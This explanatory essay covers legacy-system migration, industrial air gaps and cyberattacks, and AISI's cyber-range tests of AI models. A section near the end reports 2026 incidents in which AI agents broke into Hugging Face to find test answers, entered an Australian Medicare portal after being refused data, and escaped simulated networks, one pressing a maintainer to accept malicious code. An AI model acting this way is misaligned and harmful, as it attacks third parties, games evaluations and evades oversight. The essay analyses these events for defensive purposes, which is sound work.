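The published measurements are less impressive than Bun, but they come from older models. *COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested translation from COBOL to Java on 143 short programming exercises. The best result came from GPT-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. About 141 of its translations compiled, and 128 passed every test. The other 13 or so ran incorrectly, but a bank that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted them.

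Translating Java into COBOL was far harder. GPT-oss-120B translated only about 4 per cent of the programs correctly, while a smaller model that the researchers had trained specially on COBOL managed 35 per cent. Most companies want to leave COBOL, so this direction matters less for replacing old systems, but the ability to write COBOL affects how well AI can maintain them.

Newer models would presumably do better, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could translate a bank's system, because the exercises are small, self-contained puzzles. AI models drafted the COBOL versions and the researchers corrected them by hand, so the exercises contain none of the forgotten rules found in old systems. A model that translated 99.9 per cent of programs correctly would still get about five wrong in a system of 5,000, and the bank could not tell from the success rate which programs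 those were.

A bank that converts a COBOL program to Java has to show that the old and new programs do the same thing. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) points out that no method can decide this for every pair of programs, which mathematicians proved long ago. Existing tools can prove equivalence in certain cases, but not between COBOL and Java. Experts can compare the programs by reading them, but this takes too long for large systems, and COBOL experts are scarce. AI models can also compare them, but are less reliable where the code depends on CICS, IBM software that manages transactions on mainframes, because they often lack enough knowledge of it.

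The mathematical limit rules out a method that works for all possible programs, but this matters less in practice because a bank only needs to check its own. The interest rule depends only on the balance, so a computer could compare both versions for every balance from one cent to €1 million, which is 100 million cases, in minutes at most. Programs are harder to check when their results depend on the order of the night's jobs, on old files or on what another system sent last week.

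A bank could also use the old system to build something like Bun's test suite, by recording several years of inputs and outputs, feeding the same inputs to the new system and comparing the results. AI could write the comparison tools, sort millions of mismatches by cause and suggest inputs for rules that rarely apply. It could also set the test system's clock to 29 February to test leap-day rules without waiting for a leap year. This help with testing is probably the best reason to expect AI to shorten migrations by more than the time it saves on translation. Someone would still have to decide, for each mismatch, whether the old behaviour was a rule or a mistake.

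### Reading the code and moving the bank

AI companies' claims are strongest for the early stages of modernisation. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that AI could cut the time needed to modernise COBOL systems from years to quarters, largely by mapping which programs depend on each other and documenting what they do. The American bank Morgan Stanley has its own AI tool, which turns old code into plain-English descriptions that developers use to write new code. In June 2025 the bank told the Wall Street Journal that the tool had processed nine million lines of legacy code that year and saved developers about 280,000 hours. That works out at one hour saved for every 32 lines, which is plausible for unfamiliar code, but the estimate is the bank's own and doesn't show how many systems were replaced.

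The completed federal modernisations do not show whether AI makes old systems easier to change. Of the three completed from GAO's 2019 list of ten, two finished by April 2023, before AI tools could do much of this work.

How much time AI saves depends on how a project divides its time. Suppose a bank expects to spend six years replacing an old system, with two years for understanding and translating the code, two for testing and parallel running, and two for moving data, training staff and switching customers over in groups. If AI made the first stage almost instant, the project would still take four years. If AI also halved the second stage, the project would take three. Speeding up the last stage depends on people outside the bank, including the tax office that reads its files, and on how much risk the bank's managers and regulator will accept in a single weekend's switchover.

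At TSB, faster coding might have delivered the platform by the original date, but it would not have made anyone test the second data centre. In El Dorado, a perfect configuration file would not have fixed the faulty fibre line. AI could have helped at TSB by comparing the data centres' settings, and in El Dorado by noticing that the router's second failure looked like a line fault, if it had access to the equipment and somebody acted on the warning.

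AI might keep some old systems in use for longer. A bank that can no longer hire COBOL programmers has a strong reason to replace its ledger. If AI can explain the code to new employees and change it safely, the shortage becomes less urgent, and managers may reasonably decide that a working 39-year-old program is less risky than a new one. Security flaws that nobody can patch would still be a reason to replace the system, especially as AI gets better at finding them.

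## Do air gaps and physical safeguards keep software from disrupting infrastructure?

An organisation that cannot patch or replace an old system can still cut it off from people who might exploit its flaws. Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on this more than banks do, because their operational technology often runs for decades and installing a patch may mean stopping the plant. They also have physical safeguards, such as a boiler's valves and an operator who can turn it off by hand, which a bank's ledger lacks because it exists only as data.

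### How a plant protects a boiler

Suppose a town gets its heat from a gas-fired boiler that runs at a pressure of 10 bar. A controller, a small industrial computer beside the boiler, opens and closes the gas valve. Operators in a control room watch the pressure on their screens and send commands to the controller. The company's office staff use another network for email and invoices.

Engineers arrange these networks in layers, with the office at the top and the machines at the bottom. They call this the Purdue model, after the American university where it originated. Firewalls between the layers block all traffic except what the company allows. If the accountants need to know how much gas the boiler burned, they read a copy of the figures on a server between the office and the control room, so no office computer has to contact the controller.

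A filtered connection still lets some traffic through, and an intruder who takes over a permitted computer can send commands that look legitimate. A one-way link, or data diode, is stricter. In a typical design, a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the office's end. The office can receive data from the plant, but no program there can send anything back through the link, because the office's end has no transmitter. Neither arrangement is a true air gap, which has no cable or radio link.

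Even an air-gapped plant has to let some code in. The controller occasionally needs a new program, and the manufacturer's technician has to diagnose faults. At careful plants, staff scan memory sticks on a separate computer before use and give technicians a laptop that never leaves the site. Plants without an air gap may allow remote maintenance, but staff open the connection only for an agreed job while an operator watches. These precautions all depend on staff following procedure.

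The remaining safeguards work even if a harmful command reaches the boiler. Suppose an attacker tells the controller to raise the pressure to 20 bar. A safety system with its own sensor and computer cuts off the gas at 12 bar. If that fails, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at 13 bar, so the boiler never reaches 20 bar, however good the attacker's code is.

But the town still loses its heating, because the safety system protects the boiler by shutting it down. An attacker who fails to destroy the boiler can therefore still leave the town cold until the operators restart the boiler, working the valves by hand if necessary.

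Attackers can also target the safety system, since it is usually a computer too. In 2017 intruders installed malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left the switch in the position that allowed it.

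### How common are real air gaps?

In 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, assessors had never found a control network that was fully separate from the business network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two.

Later figures also suggest that real air gaps are uncommon. Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, found undisclosed or uncontrolled external connections in 70 per cent of its customer assessments in 2021 and 53 per cent in 2022. The others may have had connections that their owners knew about and filtered, so the share with a true air gap was probably well below half. In 2024 the internet-scanning company Censys counted about 145,000 industrial control devices reachable from the public internet, though some of them probably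 control only less important systems, such as a building's heating.

Nuclear plants are an exception. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, says plants isolate their key control systems with air gaps or hardware that enforces the separation. Federal rules on protecting those systems give operators a strong reason to do so.

None of these figures comes from a random sample, and nobody appears to have counted air gaps across whole industries. A company that asks Dragos for help may have worse security than its competitors, or may take security more seriously.

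Companies keep adding connections to get data from their machines, for instance to predict when a pump will fail, and AI tools may add more. Rowe's *Principles for AI use in OT* quotes Rob Demain, the head of a security company, who warns that AI's links to cloud services create new ways into plants. Demain sells protection against such risks, but any tool that sends a plant's readings to an outside server does need a connection. A one-way link would be enough for a tool that only predicts faults, though not for one that adjusts the pump.

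### Stuxnet: across an air gap

The best-known attack on an isolated site used a program called Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Natanz had no direct connection to the internet. According to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) by the security company Symantec, the attackers first infected five organisations in Iran. Stuxnet could then spread on removable drives, presumably carried by people who had work to do at Natanz. In 2019 journalists reported that a person recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get it inside. The air gap did not stop the attack, but it meant the attackers had to find a person with access to the site.

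Stuxnet also took a lot of preparation. Symantec estimated that writing it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers used four previously unknown flaws in Windows and two stolen certificates that made the software look genuine. They needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz and probably a copy of it to practise on. Symantec later found an earlier version that was in development by 2005, five years before Stuxnet was discovered.

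Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, but it was designed to interfere only with equipment that matched its target, so almost all of those infections had no physical effect. Spreading was much easier than doing damage, because damage required knowledge of one particular plant.

Researchers still disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded in December 2010 that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The institute inferred this from inspectors' counts, which showed that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. The journalist Kim Zetter reports that up to 10 per cent failed in a normal year, which would be about 900, so the losses were unusual because they happened within a few months.

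The same institute found that Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence of any effect was circumstantial and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its programme. On either account, one of the most elaborate programs ever written delayed part of Iran's uranium programme, perhaps by months, but did not stop it.

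### Ukraine: power back within hours

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The US government's response team for industrial control systems, which interviewed staff at the companies, analysed the attack in detail in 2016. The American grid's information-sharing centre also analysed it in detail that year, with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

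The companies' office networks and control systems were linked by filtered connections rather than separated by air gaps. The attackers entered the office networks through email and spent about six months there. They obtained credentials for the remote connections staff used to reach the control systems, then used those connections on the day of the attack to switch off substations, including 30 at one company.

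The outages lasted between one and six hours. The attackers had damaged the remote-control equipment to prevent a quick recovery, so the companies could not reverse the commands from the control room and sent staff to the substations to switch the power back on by hand. For months afterwards, the companies had to run parts of their networks with less automation, but customers had power. Manual operation therefore limited how long the blackout lasted, even though the attackers had got past every barrier meant to keep them out.

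A year later, attackers targeted a transmission substation near Kyiv with more automated software that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. The city lost about a fifth of its power for around an hour. Recovery was no slower than after the earlier attack because staff again restored power manually.

Not every company could recover this way. Zetter reported in 2016 that many American power systems lacked a manual backup. Replacing substation crews with remote control saves wages, but a company may need those crews to end a blackout.

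### Poland: a network that only seemed separate

The best-documented recent case is the attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, lists as targets more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat-and-power plant with almost half a million customers. The attackers' only aim was destruction, which CERT Polska compared to arson.

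*Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers reached control systems at Polish energy facilities through exposed remote connections. They disrupted communications and affected industrial equipment. A wind turbine can keep turning after the grid company loses contact with it, and *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that electricity generation and heat supply continued.

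CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, disclosed a more successful attack that also took place in December 2025. Attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

Investigators took over three months to find out that the attackers had got in through a private APN, a part of a mobile phone network that a company reserves for its own devices. Companies often regard such a network as separate from the outside world. This one had a configuration error that let any device on it contact any other, so an attacker with one device could reach the plant. CERT Polska surveyed other organisations and found that the same configuration was common in Poland, and it believes the same is true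 abroad. Other plants may therefore be less isolated than their managers think.

Analysts agree less on who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group.

### What have AI models done on simulated networks?

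People carried out the attacks on Natanz and Ukraine over months or years. If AI can do the same work in hours, isolation may protect less than these cases suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' ability to do such work on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates an office network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as four connected networks with about 20 computers in total. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", imitates a network with industrial controls, and an attack on it has seven steps. "Zero Energy", despite its name, is also an office network, but it is better protected and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker.

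| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (office) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (office) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
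| Zero Energy (protected office) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (protected office) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted run |
| Zero Energy (protected office) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The early failures on the industrial range happened in its office part, so they did not show that industrial controls are hard for AI. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that Anthropic's model got stuck there and never reached the controls. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the office part. Weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

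Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker may not need a high rate. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If the plant's staff notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

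The office and industrial ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, so the tests did not measure whether they could break in. Completing "Cooling Tower" shows that a model can attack a small, undefended industrial network, but not how long a real plant would be out of action or whether its relief valves would work.

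AISI's "Zero Energy" cyber range, for which it published results in December 2026, had some of the missing defences, including automatic protection on each computer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

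This range still had no security team, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and switched off some of Windows' protections. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. This was much the same kind of mistake as the one in Poland, and in both cases the people who set up the network had not noticed it.

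A security team would have 15 hours to notice an attacker who spends that long inside a real network, but it is less clear whether the team would do so. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in about half of the evasion tasks, hardly more than its predecessor. It did not break into any fully hardened target. Since the same model solved "Zero Energy" every time, Irregular and the organisation behind "Zero Energy" evidently mean different things by a hardened network.

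Safeguards built into AI models help only while attackers have to access those models through their developers. In July 2026, AISI estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best restricted models on its tests.

### AI and real industrial equipment

The American consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial equipment in its own laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight attack goals, including taking control of a robotic arm and moving it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone. A security team that takes up to 15 hours to catch an intruder would probably be too late to stop such an attack.

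The firm advises companies on security, so it gains if they worry about such attacks. It also designed the defences and the goals, and the models paused for human approval before anything physical happened. Firewalls and separated networks slowed the models, but the models often found another route. In one run, a setting on the equipment itself blocked a remote command to start a motor. A setting that staff can change only at the machine is useful for the same reason as the key switch in Saudi Arabia, provided they leave it in the right position.

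The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' ordinary commands, which a skilled engineer could also have used. They did in one run what had previously taken several specialists days. This weakens an argument in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that predates today's AI models. CSET expected machine learning of physical processes to make advanced attackers better without helping less skilled ones. An AI model that reads manuals and diagnoses its own mistakes could help both.

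Real attackers have achieved less with AI so far. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that attackers who targeted a Mexican water utility in January 2026 used Anthropic's Claude to find a promising route to the controls but failed to get in. The study it covers, by the security company Frenos, found that the three best models produced workable attack plans about nine times out of ten. But the study tested planning, not execution, and some plans assumed access that the attacker did not have.

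### Entry, damage and duration

Isolation mainly limits how attackers get code into a plant. A firewall is software that someone configured, so a more skilled attacker is more likely to get past it. A one-way link blocks incoming code however sophisticated it is, provided the plant has no forgotten second connection. With an air gap, an attacker needs a person or object to carry the code across, and smarter code doesn't remove that need, although it can choose the right moment to act once it is inside.

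Independent safety systems and mechanical limits reduce physical damage. This can also shorten disruptions, because operators can restart an undamaged turbine in hours or days, while a replacement may take months to arrive. But these safeguards protect against dangers that engineers foresaw, such as excessive pressure. The attackers at Natanz looked for ways to wear out centrifuges without triggering the existing protection.

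Manual operation can shorten an outage whoever the attacker is, but it needs people. Suppose an electricity company has 30 crews, each of which can restart one substation an hour. They can restore power in an hour if an attacker switches off 30 substations, but need ten hours if the attacker switches off 300. Attacking 300 substations with software may take little more effort than attacking 30 if they all use the same equipment. A simultaneous attack on many sites is therefore the most worrying possibility, and FERC tightened the rules on low-impact grid systems because of this risk.

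Recent attacks show that less well-protected sites can suffer disruption without AI. Help Net Security reports that attackers caused flooding or loss of water pressure in at least seven American states within six months in 2026, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

### Disruption without reaching the machines

These safeguards may not matter if an attacker can stop a plant by attacking its office systems. On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer. Criminals had encrypted data on the company's office systems after entering through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

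Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the Senate a month later that the company had shut the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to its control systems. The company stopped all 5,500 miles in little more than an hour. Investigators found no evidence that the criminals had reached the controls. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May, five days after the shutdown. In the meantime, thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

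Attackers who reached the controls in Ukraine caused a blackout of a few hours, while the attack on Colonial Pipeline led to a five-day shutdown even though the attackers apparently never reached the controls. The company itself chose to shut the pipeline down, which was reasonable if managers could not tell whether the attack had spread from the business network to the control network. A one-way link between the two would have given them better grounds to keep pumping.

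The company may also have had a commercial reason. CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was worried about being unable to bill customers accurately. A pipeline can move fuel without a working billing system, but its owner may not want to run it that way.

Software can disrupt government services without affecting any industrial equipment, because some departments rely on their office networks to provide those services. In late 2026, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, were down for days after what Engadget describes as an AI-powered hack.

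An operator can also prepare to run without its office network. In 2022 the US pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million against Colonial, alleging that inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the shortages. A pipeline company that has practised working without that network can record deliveries at the pumps and send the bills later. It would still have to rebuild its office systems, but drivers could buy fuel in the meantime.

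## Do access controls stop someone who does not ask permission?

Change control binds the employees who follow it, but the criminals who broke into Colonial Pipeline's office network filed no change request. An intruder needs only a working credential or a position that the organisation already trusts, such as that of a software supplier. (Someone to whom managers deliberately give access, whether an official or an AI agent, does not even have to steal it.)

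Suppose an intruder wants the fee rule to pay its fees into his own account. He might steal the operations engineer's credential or hide a few lines of code in an update from the company that supplies the bank's payments software.

| Control | Employee | Intruder with a stolen credential | Hostile code in a supplier's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change request and approval | Has to pass | Skips it | Passes, because the update looks routine |
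| Tests before deployment | Has to pass | Skips them | Passes if the code does nothing unusual during testing |
| Least privilege | Applies | Applies, at the engineer's level | Applies, at the level of the supplier's program |
| Limits that another system enforces | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Monitoring | Applies | Applies, unless the credential can switch it off | Applies, but staff expect the program to be active |

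The controls in the first two rows caused almost all of the fee rule's delay, and they do the least to stop the intruder. A bank that sped them up would lose little protection against theft, though it might let more honest mistakes through.

Change control helps against intruders indirectly, because it produces a list of approved changes, which makes any other change suspicious. The NERC rule that power companies look for unauthorised changes every 35 days is based on this idea. But an intruder who starts on a random day and needs five days has about an 86 per cent chance of finishing between two checks, so a company would do better to compare the files every hour.

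### Bangladesh Bank: 35 orders for $951 million

In February 2016, thieves who had spent months inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank used its credentials for SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send each other payment orders. According to a 2018 US Justice Department complaint against a North Korean programmer, they sent 35 orders totaling $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the central bank's dollars. The messages came from the right terminal with the right credentials, so SWIFT delivered them. Like the production server that receives the fee rule, SWIFT checked who was sending the order but not whether the bank wanted the payment.

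The New York Fed paid five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30. According to a July 2016 Reuters reconstruction, the Fed had first rejected all 35 because they lacked required details, but the thieves corrected and resent them the same day. A coincidence then stopped most of them. Many named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also in the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. The sanctions filter flagged the word, and staff looked at the orders more closely.

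One of the five payments, for $20 million, was meant for a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the money came back.

The other $81 million reached four accounts at the branch in Manila. The thieves had interfered with the printer that gave staff in Dhaka a paper record of each transfer, and they had timed the theft around days when offices were closed. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, the New York Fed was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. The Manila branch did not deal with the request to stop the payments until Tuesday, when most of the money had left the accounts or was leaving them. Much of it went to casinos, and the authorities recovered only about $15 million in the following months.

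The thieves therefore got away with 8.5 per cent of what they ordered. The controls stopped the rest because of a street name and a misspelling of "foundation". The thieves would have avoided both problems by using a different branch and checking their spelling, and AI rarely makes spelling mistakes.

A check on the pattern of payments would have been harder to evade. According to Reuters, Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed fewer than two payment orders per working day over the previous eight months, none of them to individuals. The 35 orders arrived in one day, and most named individuals. If the New York Fed had held every large payment to a new recipient until someone at Bangladesh Bank confirmed it by telephone, the thieves could not have removed that rule with Bangladesh Bank's credentials, because the rule would have been in the Fed's system. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because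 no program enforced it, so the Fed's software would have had to enforce this rule, even over a weekend when nobody answered the phone. Bangladesh Bank would have had to accept that some of its legitimate payments would arrive late.

### SolarWinds: hostile code in an approved update

In 2020 attackers used their victims' own procedures to get in, whereas the thieves in Dhaka had gone around the bank's. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The attackers added hostile code to Orion before the company packaged and signed the updates it distributed between March and June. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

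A customer who followed every rule would have installed the compromised updates. They came from SolarWinds and carried its genuine digital signature, so a power company that checked the supplier's identity and looked for tampering, as NERC requires, would have found nothing wrong. Testing would probably not have helped either, because Orion worked normally and the hostile code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation.

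Waiting a day to install updates would have avoided CrowdStrike's faulty file, but not the hostile code in Orion. Nobody publicly identified that code until December, about nine months after the first hostile updates. If a customer waits nine months before installing anything, attackers can use every flaw that suppliers have repaired in the meantime.

SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the hostile updates. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had used its updates to break into fewer than 100 customers. On either count, under 1 per cent of the installations led to a deeper intrusion.

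The attackers were spies who wanted particular secrets, and they left most of the networks alone, so the escape of the other 99 per cent is not evidence of good controls. Each further intrusion would have taken skilled people's time and made discovery more likely. If AI agents can do that work, saving time becomes a weaker reason to leave a network alone, but the risk of discovery remains.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that it had seen networks block the hostile code's attempts to contact its makers, and that the attackers got no further on those networks. A program that monitors a company's own network seldom needs to connect to unfamiliar computers on the internet, so blocking such connections applies least privilege to the program. It works even if nobody suspects the supplier.

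The operation ended because staff at FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, became suspicious. They noticed that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account, and they asked the employee, who knew nothing about it. FireEye then traced the intrusion to Orion and published what to look for, which let thousands of other Orion customers check their own networks.

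### AI agents on real systems in 2026

In three incidents in mid-2026, AI agents working on tests or research tasks took unauthorised action on the real internet. Nobody had told them to attack the organisations involved.

The most serious incident was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July, looking for answers to a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached several internal clusters of computers, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*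 adds that the only customer-facing data the agents compromised was in five datasets with solutions to such tests.

Most of the individual barriers held. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but that the actions together gave them access. The failures also helped hide the successes. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of faint signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

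The monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, eventually flagged the intrusion. Staff then revoked the credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had been active over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

Recovery also depended on AI. The company first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model running on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Organisations planning for such an incident should find out beforehand which tools will work.

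The agents' behaviour also limited the damage. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it chose an option that only simulates the effect. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would not have done this, so the small amount of damage is weak evidence of how much Hugging Face's controls would have prevented.

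OpenAI had its own chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its role. After an internal investigation, the company asked to have its credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

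Early on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the portal had denied it some information, and nobody on the Australian side noticed. According to OpenAI's notification, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

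According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal was a legacy system that held aggregate statistics and was separate from Medicare's main systems. Its old software may have made entry easier, but the agent found little there that could harm anyone. The government called the impact relatively minor and plans to move the data to a better-protected site. Separating data in this way limits what an intruder can steal, even when monitoring fails.

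Monitoring failed for almost three months. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email sat in a public inbox for about a day and a half before anyone saw it, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have remained undiscovered without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

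The third incident happened during AISI's own tests on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs. In ten of them, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

These rates do not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means.

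In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and pressed the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it. The agent had no credential to add the code itself, and the maintainer rejected it in ordinary code review. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant. Reviewers who approve most changes without comment, as many did at the customer-support company whose output doubled, would be less likely to catch such code.

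On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team relied on general monitoring because nobody was watching the tests as they ran. During those three days, later agents had found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

### Four barriers and a hundred targets

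These incidents don't show how often intruders succeed, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Even a known success rate for one organisation can be misleading, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a thief has to pass four barriers at a bank. He needs a credential, a way to get from the account it opens to the payments system, a payment small enough to stay under an automatic limit, and enough time to move the money before anyone notices. If he passes each barrier half the time and the outcomes are independent, he succeeds in about 6 per cent of his attempts (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2).

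Suppose he tries 100 such banks. The chance that all of them keep him out is (15/16)^100, or about 0.16 per cent, so he is 99.8 per cent likely to get into at least one. On average, he will get into about six.

| Barriers at each bank | Chance of success at one bank | Chance of at least one success at 100 banks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95.8% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 32% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 4.8% |

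A fifth barrier halves each bank's risk but hardly changes the thief's chance of robbing at least one bank. Every bank would need eleven barriers to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

The assumption that the barriers are independent is often wrong. A single stolen administrator's credential may open the payments system, raise the limit and switch off the alarm, defeating three of the four barriers at once. Organisations also differ in how careful they are. Suppose the thief has an 80 per cent chance of passing each barrier at the careless half of banks and a 20 per cent chance at the careful half. The average for each barrier is still 50 per cent, but he gets through all four at 41 per cent of the careless banks and 0.16 per cent of the careful ones. His overall success rate is therefore about 21 per cent, rather than the 6 per cent expected if the barriers were independent.

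Repeated attempts weaken the barriers further. If the thief can try each one ten times and nobody reacts, he gets through all four 99.6 per cent of the time. This is the main reason to worry about agents like those at Hugging Face, which could fail thousands of times and keep trying. A bank that locks the account after the third failure and calls the engineer removes most of that advantage.

The targets may not be independent either. If all 100 banks use the same software with the same settings, an attack that works at one will work at all of them. The chance of at least one success then falls from 99.8 to 6 per cent, but a success means losing all 100 banks at once, so the average number of losses remains six. SolarWinds was closer to this case, because one intrusion at the supplier gave the attackers a way into thousands of networks. Shared software can also help the defenders, because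 the first victim can tell all the others where to look.

For these reasons, controls may protect one specific target much better than they protect a whole group of targets. A thief who only wants money can take it from any bank whose controls fail. Someone who wants to alter the interest rate in one bank's ledger gains nothing from breaking into the other 99, and has the 6 per cent chance of getting in, or less if that bank has spent more on security. A central bank can afford eleven barriers, while the owner of a public statistics portal will probably not pay for them. Attackers who can choose any target will often end up in places that hold little of value, as the agent in Australia did.

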